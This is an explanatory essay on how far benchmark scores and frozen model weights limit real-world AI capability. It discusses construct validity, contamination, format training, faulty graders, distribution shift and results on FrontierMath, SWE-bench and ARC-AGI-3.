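# How far benchmark scores and frozen weights limit what AI systems can do in the real world

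## What do benchmark scores and frozen weights each limit?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text, computer code or commands for other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the strongest ones, and people use them for programming, research and office work. Most of what the public hears about how good a model is comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems roughly as a university uses an entrance exam to compare applicants. Nearly all of these models are also frozen at release, which means that using them doesn't change them, and they stay the same until their developer replaces them.

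People give two arguments that AI systems can do less in the real world than they appear to. One is that benchmark scores, like exam results, are a poor guide to how well a system will do real work. The other is that a system with frozen weights never learns from the job, so it will fall short of a worker who does. Some people conclude that scaling up present methods is less dangerous than it sounds. But the arguments are separate, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

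### From training to a score

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which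 means getting a model to act as its developer and users intend.

In frozen deployment, the developer stops training a version of the model once it is released, so its weights are the same after the millionth conversation as after the first. The developer may well train the next version on records of how people used this one, but users get any gains from that training only when the new version replaces the old one.

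A frozen model can still learn during a conversation. Its context window is the text it can consider at once, and if a user puts a company's style guide there, the model will usually follow it. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It lasts only as long as the text stays in the window, so developers add external memory, such as notes, files or databases that the system writes and later reads. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, used to summarize a long session whenever the window filled up, and lost details each time. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

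None of that changes the model's weights. Continual learning, as researchers mostly use the term, would go further. The system would acquire lasting skills and knowledge from successive experience without losing earlier ones. That last condition is hard to meet because training a network on new material tends to damage its earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model on its own only produces output. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that uses a scaffold to take many actions to complete a task is called an agent. A benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

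FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example of how the parts fit together. Its hardest section is Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The scaffold gives the model one problem, a tool for running Python code and a budget of a million tokens, and makes it answer once it has used 660,000 of them. The model hands in a short program that returns the answer. A grader then awards one point or none. ("Grader" means whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct, which elsewhere may be a human or another model.)

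FrontierMath gives no credit for the argument, and a model can reach a correct answer without a proof that a mathematician would accept. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, models had between them solved three of the problems, and those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) recounts this in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Whether those models had research-level mathematical ability or were just good at guessing is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test, can fail even when the test is sound, because of distribution shift, in which the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on.

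### Capability, typical performance and effect

Capability is what a system can do under a given elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out an ability. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, on Tier 4 in two different set-ups, the model scored 13% both times but solved some different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* puts the combined total at 17%, so neither run showed everything the model could do.

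In 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, reports that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale to the public, to reproduce the result. The mathematician knew the conjecture was false, which is a large hint, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the reproduction suggests that much of what many people took for a jump in ability was already present in a released model before anyone had elicited it.

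Typical performance is what users get with ordinary prompts and whatever settings they have. The scores in developers' announcements are mostly closer to a measure of capability. OpenAI, for example, reports Astra's maximum scores at any level of effort, and notes that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, where outputs may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

A system's effect in the world is a third matter, which depends on who uses it, for what, and what they would have done otherwise. One direct measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI help than without it. Cruder measures count signs that people used AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.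 Some of that rise may just be mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI.

People often mistake one of these for another. A time horizon, for instance, measures a model's capability on particular tasks with a particular scaffold. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Because it is given in hours, it sounds like a fact about jobs.

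### Two senses of "bound"

People mean different things by "bound" when they say that benchmarks bound what AI can do and when they say that frozen weights do.

A benchmark score is evidence about what a system can do, so it limits what we can justifiably believe about the system, and it can be too high or too low. A score may be too high because of contamination, meaning that test questions got into the training data. This is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 as a check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* treats this as no statistically meaningful difference, and the gap is in the opposite direction from what one would expect if access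 had helped.

Benchmark scores can also understate what a model can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* logs several such cases. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem. Two months earlier it had raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got zero on three of the 48 problems because the connection to the model failed on every retry.

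Freezing a model's weights can stop the system from gaining an ability it lacks, whether or not anyone has measured the system correctly, and a better test doesn't change the model. Lasting learning would change it, but wouldn't leave people better informed about it. They would probably know less, because their old measurements would go out of date.

An imaginary office illustrates the difference between the two limits. It hires a new employee to handle supplier invoices and starts using a frozen model for the same work on the same day. Both first take a test of 100 old invoices. The employee gets 70 right and the model gets 95.

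Real invoices are messier than those in the test. Suppliers send blurred scans or dispute a bill halfway through. In the first month, the employee and the model each handle about 80% of cases properly, so the employee's test score was too low and the model's was too high. The scores limited what the office manager knew about how well each would do the job, and a month of checking their work has removed that limit.

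By the sixth month the employee is at 97%. She has learned which supplier bills twice every December, which colleague is slow to approve things, and how to spot a suspicious total, though she would struggle to explain how she does it. The model is still at 80% and makes the same mistakes it made in the first week. The manager now knows the model very well, but that doesn't improve it. Notes would help with the December supplier, since a scaffold can put that fact in the context window each time. They might help less with spotting suspicious totals. With its weights frozen, the model won't learn on the job anything that notes and instructions can't supply.

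So the employee's test score was inaccurate, but she could still learn. After the first month, people know how well the model does the job, but it doesn't improve because its weights are frozen. Frozen weights don't always limit a model, though. If the job were only copying totals from neatly typed invoices, which the model could already do without error, it would have nothing to learn, however inaccurate its test score was.

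### How quickly hard benchmarks run out

This has become more pressing because benchmarks saturate so quickly, meaning that models soon score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

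Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose faster still. Epoch AI added the tier in 2025 because models were getting too good at the first three. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems, each spending some weeks on a question from their own field with an answer that a computer could check. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades. 量子位 puts the best score when the tier opened in July 2025 at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, with most leading models at zero. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by June 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September GPT-6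 Astra reached 97.6%.

These numbers don't all refer to the same test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had assumed that 10% of FrontierMath problems were faulty, and called that assumption conservative. In a later audit, two AI models screened the problems for anything suspicious and mathematicians checked them one by one. The new version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. If all 19 faults had caused the grader to reject right answers, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the original 50 problems. Part of the rise from 38% to 75% therefore probably comes from better questions. But after any plausible correction, going from about 5% to nearly everything in 14 months would still be fast.

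Two of the 43 problems are public, so 97.6% presumably means 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is some evidence, at least for this problem, that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

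Models scored lower on other tests of research mathematics over the same period. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that in June 2026, when Fable 5 stood at 88% on Tier 4, the best model got six or seven out of ten on a set of research-level problems called First Proof. Ten questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved problems chosen from a list of 652. It required a full proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, but 3% is not a poor score on problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve.

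Scores on tests closer to finished work are also lower than the mathematics scores. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but, in the same announcement, 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists among its tests of professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model in that comparison, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench.

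## Why can a high benchmark score fail to carry over to real use?

Astra's results show that a very high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on another, let alone good work in an office. At least five problems can make a score either overstate or understate a model's ability, and one benchmark can have several of them at once.

### Testing the wrong thing

A test may not measure the ability it is named after. The terms for this problem come from psychology, where testers have long had to justify measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and predictive validity is one way of checking this. Two others are content validity, which means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and ecological validity, which means that the tasks and conditions resemble the real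 setting.

The invoice test in the imaginary office had low content validity if none of the 100 old invoices was in dispute, and low ecological validity if they were all clean scans. Its predictive validity was also poor, because it put the model 25 points ahead of an employee who turned out to do the job equally well. A test can have predictive validity without the other two kinds. For example, a mental arithmetic test involves no invoices, but it might still predict who handles them well.

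*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how benchmark makers handle these problems. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model narrowed them further to 522. From these, 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the choice of tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims.

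Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores.

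More than a quarter of the benchmarks used data that was easy to get, which can skew the tasks in ways that are hard to notice. For example, if a benchmark reuses an exam that students take without calculators, its questions will use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score won't predict how well a model handles harder ones.

These counts depend on judgment. Two reviewers who rated the same 46 papers agreed only moderately beyond chance, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

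Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability being tested, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. They applied these to GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Treating it as a test of logical reasoning is a problem, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well on it.

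This kind of mismatch can make a score too low or too high. A model that reasons well but gets the required answer format wrong receives too low a score for reasoning, and about a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular format. The more common mistake is treating a good score on a narrow test as proof of a broad ability, which makes a model look better than it is.

### Questions the model has already seen

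Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or answers, raises scores. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, was especially exposed to it because the problems come from real bug reports in public software projects, where the fixes are also public. For each problem, the model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

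For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given only the problem's ID.

There is some evidence that models benefited from having seen the problems before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

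Even training a model directly on a test can raise its score less than one might expect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights was trained on about 14,000 examples, including three full copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, so it still got nearly half the questions wrong. The same model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million.

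Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, mostly by searching for matching text. This misses training examples that pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the training data of Olmo 3, which they could search because its developers publish it. They searched 1% of the pre-training data and all of the later training data, and found near-copies of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies.

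They then measured how much near-copies of test questions in training data raise scores. They rewrote half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in long stories, and added the rewrites to training data at about the rate they had estimated for real near-copies. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data, though the rewrites covered none of those questions. The questions in a benchmark evidently have enough in common that training on some of them raises scores on the rest.

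It's less clear whether the gain stops there. Olmo 3 didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but its score on those was close to chance anyway. In another experiment, near-copies of MBPP questions also raised its score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as debunking what language models can do.

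### Practising the format

A developer can also raise a model's score on a test without showing it any of the test's questions, by training it on questions of the same form. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating. They tested 56 base models, which haven't gone through the later stages of training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With equal training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on questions of the relevant type, the lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

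Newer models' lead on MMLU could also have come from memorized questions, so the researchers checked two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, where newer models had no significant advantage. These benchmarks are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models pulled ahead by about as much as they had on MMLU. The questions hadn't changed, so the newer models were probably just better at the multiple-choice format.

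Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models specially trained for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those models beat their base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all of the models, including the base model, on the benchmark. They trained each model on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions without an answer key, rewarding each answer that matched the one the model gave most often to that question. After this training, the gap largely disappeared. Models that had learned from the output of a much stronger model kept an advantage, so special training can teach more than the format.

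Practice with a benchmark's format raises a model's score relative to its performance on work in other formats, and an unfamiliar format lowers the score. Wang and Heckel also tested their model on a benchmark of clinical cases, where it did badly at first. After the same kind of training, its accuracy was comparable to doctors'. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, though, whose developers have had plenty of time to train them on every common format.

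Whether training on benchmark-style tasks makes a score misleading depends on the job. In the Microsoft opinion piece *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz points out that developers train models on tasks shaped like SWE-bench, in which the model gets a code repository and resolves one reported issue. A company may want something different, such as a new feature that uses three internal libraries and follows the team's own conventions. But if a team mostly resolves issues in well-known repositories, this training prepares the model for the team's actual work.

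### Faulty questions and graders

SWE-bench Verified also had faults that made models look worse. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced programmers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that weren't part of the task. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem statement, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. In one of these problems, the tests cover three bugs, but the problem statement describes only one.

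The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a good model kept failing, where one would expect more faults. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and part of the apparent slowdown may have been models approaching that ceiling. A model could still score higher by remembering the original fixes, so the benchmark increasingly rewarded contamination as scores neared the ceiling.

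OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

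Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests, incomplete instructions and misleading prompts make models fail unfairly, but some tests were so lax that half-finished fixes could pass. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Its code may have happened to meet some unstated requirements, or lax tests may have accepted incomplete fixes. The model may also have memorized some of the original code, since OpenAI had found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, though much less.

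FrontierMath's errors probably lowered scores in nearly every case. When the answer key is wrong, a model with the right answer loses the point, and a model will rarely match the key's wrong answer by accident. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 deleted ones in the easier tiers, in addition to the changes to Tier 4.

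### What is cheap to grade

SWE-bench was practical to build because programmers had already written tests for their own fixes, and those tests could be used for grading with little extra work. Most benchmark makers look for tasks like that, which they can describe briefly and grade automatically. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks did at least some of their scoring by exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the one in the key. Only 13% used human ratings.

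Human grading is slow and expensive. Howlett reported that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to judge the AI-written proofs for First Proof, the set of ten research-level problems. That was fast compared with peer review, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof, and some of the verdicts were still borderline. Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

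Easy grading also matters in training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Developers can therefore give models the most practice on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into benchmarks. A score can then be accurate for the benchmark's tasks but too high as an estimate for a whole job, much of which nobody can grade automatically. In software, for example, maintainers reject some code that passes every test. But some tasks that are easy to grade are far harder than most people's work, such as solving open Erdős problems with Lean proofs that a computer can check. A low score on those would be weak evidence against using a model in an office.

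### A 70% score, corrected twice

Suppose a model fixes 700 of the 1,000 bugs in a benchmark, scoring 70%. An audit then finds that the tests for 150 of the bugs reject every correct fix, and the model failed all 150. It therefore fixed 700 of the 850 bugs with working tests, or about 82%.

The auditors then discover that the model's training data contained the fixes for 350 of those 850 bugs. The model passed 340 of those 350, but only 360 (72%) of the other 500. If the two groups of bugs were about equally hard, 72% is the best estimate of how often it can fix a new bug of this kind. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the original 70% was about right by luck.

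A rival model, which had seen none of the fixes, scored 66%. It also failed the 150 faulty tasks, but it fixed 270 of the 350 bugs that the other model had seen and 390 of the remaining 500, or 78%. So the rival is better at fixing new bugs, even though it scored four points lower on the benchmark. The faulty tasks lowered both scores equally and didn't affect the ranking, which was reversed because contamination raised only the other model's score.

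### When rankings hold up

Rankings are most reliable when a benchmark's errors affect every model equally. The correction of FrontierMath comes close to this case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across all models on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore roughly right about which model was best at mathematics, but it understated how good all of them were.

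Contamination and practice with the test format vary between models, so they can distort rankings. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on the order of about three in four pairs of models.

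The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about seven pairs in eight, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from unequal preparation, and less from the models having different strengths. The models were all fairly small, though, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice.

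Benchmarks can agree with each other without predicting performance on real work, and the evidence about real work is thinner. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model set-ups on routine office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and databases. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. These findings deserve only modest weight, because Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which is promoting its own benchmark as the alternative, and the models are now well out of date.

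Mastykarz goes further in the Microsoft article, claiming that a score gives no information about a use the benchmark didn't test. That seems too strong, and it conflicts with his own advice to use benchmarks to rule out weak models. He thinks a model that scores 30% on SWE-bench probably isn't ready for production, while one that scores 90% probably has the raw ability for complex tasks. A large lead on several benchmarks is some evidence that a model is better, though a five-point lead on one of them is a poor reason to switch. To choose between models with similar scores, he suggests testing them on five to ten of one's own typical tasks, but so few tasks will only reveal large differences.

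## How far does performance fall with unfamiliar inputs, real users and attackers?

Users most need to test a model on their own tasks when those tasks differ from the benchmark's. Researchers describe this difference precisely by treating both sets of tasks as probability distributions. Let x be an input, such as an invoice, and let y be the right way to handle it. A benchmark takes its questions from a distribution P(x,y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and right answer. The cases a system handles in use come from another distribution, Q(x,y). Distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. A benchmark score estimates how often the system is right under P, but users need to know how often it is right under Q.

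P(x,y) is the product of P(x), which is how common each input is, and P(y|x), which is how likely each answer is to be the right one for that input. Either can change. Suppose the test invoices in the imaginary office were all clean scans, and the model got 95% of them right, but a quarter of the real invoices are messy, and it gets only 35% of those right. Its accuracy at work is then 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%, which is what the manager saw in the first month. The model is as good as before at each kind of invoice, and only the mix, P(x), has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Anyone who knows the model's accuracy on each kind of invoice can work out its accuracy for any mix.

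Suppose the office now requires a second signature on every invoice over £5,000. The invoices look the same as before, but the right way to handle some of them has changed. This is a change in P(y|x), or concept shift. Adding a line to the model's instructions may be enough to fix this, but somebody has to test the model again because the old results don't show how well it will follow the new rule.

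Knowing how far apart P and Q are doesn't settle much. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, start from a standard guarantee:

|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ d(P,Q)

The distance d can be the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the office, no test invoices are messy but a quarter of the real ones are, so the distance is 0.25. The guarantee is only that the model's accuracy at work is between 70% and 100%, too wide a range to help the manager much. Researchers have to measure performance to find out what usually happens.

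### Accuracy before and after a shift

Some of the cleanest measurements were made before large language models dominated the field, using image classifiers, which name the object in a photo. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. The right answers hadn't changed, since a photo of a dog still showed a dog, and the researchers kept the inputs as similar as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

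Every model still lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers estimated that the loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photos were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest photos from their pool, scores returned almost exactly to their old levels. Chance in drawing the new photos explains little of the drop, because with 10,000 of them the margin of error is at most about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test photos seemed more likely, since researchers had tuned models against them for almost a decade. But overfitting should have made the newest models' scores drop the most, and they tended to drop the least.

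A straight line predicts the new ImageNet scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 70% on the old photos should get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% should get about 68.6%. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better model stays ahead because the line relating old scores to new ones slopes upward. Someone could therefore have used the old scores to choose between the two, but the second model would have fallen short on a job that required 75% accuracy. The old scores also didn't help with near ties. The models that ranked first and fourth on the old photos were 0.4 points apart, and both got 72.2% on the new ones.

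Miller and colleagues found similar lines for much larger shifts, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. In one experiment, they trained models on satellite photos from 2002 to 2013, tested them on photos from 2016 to 2018, and scored each model only on the region of the world where it did worst. Accuracy before the shift accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy after it, once the researchers had rescaled both to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. The most likely explanation is that a new test set is usually harder for every model in roughly the same way.

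The most worrying exception involved images of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models probably relied on those details more than others, but it was impossible to tell which ones from their original scores.

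Language models seem to follow the same pattern, but only when the two tests require similar knowledge. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on tests that people had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. When the local test covered material that schools teach everywhere, Kendall's tau was as high as 0.89, which means that about 19 in 20 pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. For SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, or about three pairs in four.

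Even 0.51 may overstate how well the translated exam predicts results on SwedishFacts, because the models ranged from under 2 billion weights to over 70 billion, and large models beat small ones on most tests. When Thellmann and colleagues accounted for size and command of Swedish, the translated scores did not significantly improve predictions of SwedishFacts results, though they did improve predictions for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

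### Unfamiliar tasks

In those studies, the material changed but the task was much the same. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems on new tasks. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player makes a move by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell, then sees what happens. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by experimenting, then plan a way to win. Later levels combine things learned in earlier ones.

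The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes several steps to keep the games unfamiliar. The designers used no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". They also checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would have meant the games were too alike. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

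The score depends on how few moves a model needs. For each level the model completes, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human took by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, the level is worth 25%. At 50 moves it is worth 4%, and the test stops there. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

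When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, using twice as many moves as a human, would score 1.7%. So Opus 4.6 must have failed even introductory levels or used several times as many moves as people do.

The foundation contrasts this with humans, who it says can solve 100% of the games. It kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

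Opus 4.6 could at least read the grid and make moves. A scaffold that researchers had built by hand around a few public games raised its score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The researchers had supplied strategies that suited some games but were useless in others.

Models improved quickly over the next six months, though not at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

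The scaffolds differ in what information the model retains. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long sessions. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because they measure different things. The standard scaffold's 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter's 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products, which OpenAI says use those memory features.

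Comparing scores from different scaffolds makes progress look even faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, and that TNW had made the same comparison itself. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The memory features also don't account for most of the 99.9%. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol similar features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's score on harder games.

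With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models that could solve the games to still need much more exploration than people. Measured only by moves, Astra learns a new game at least as efficiently as a typical person who solves it. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed.

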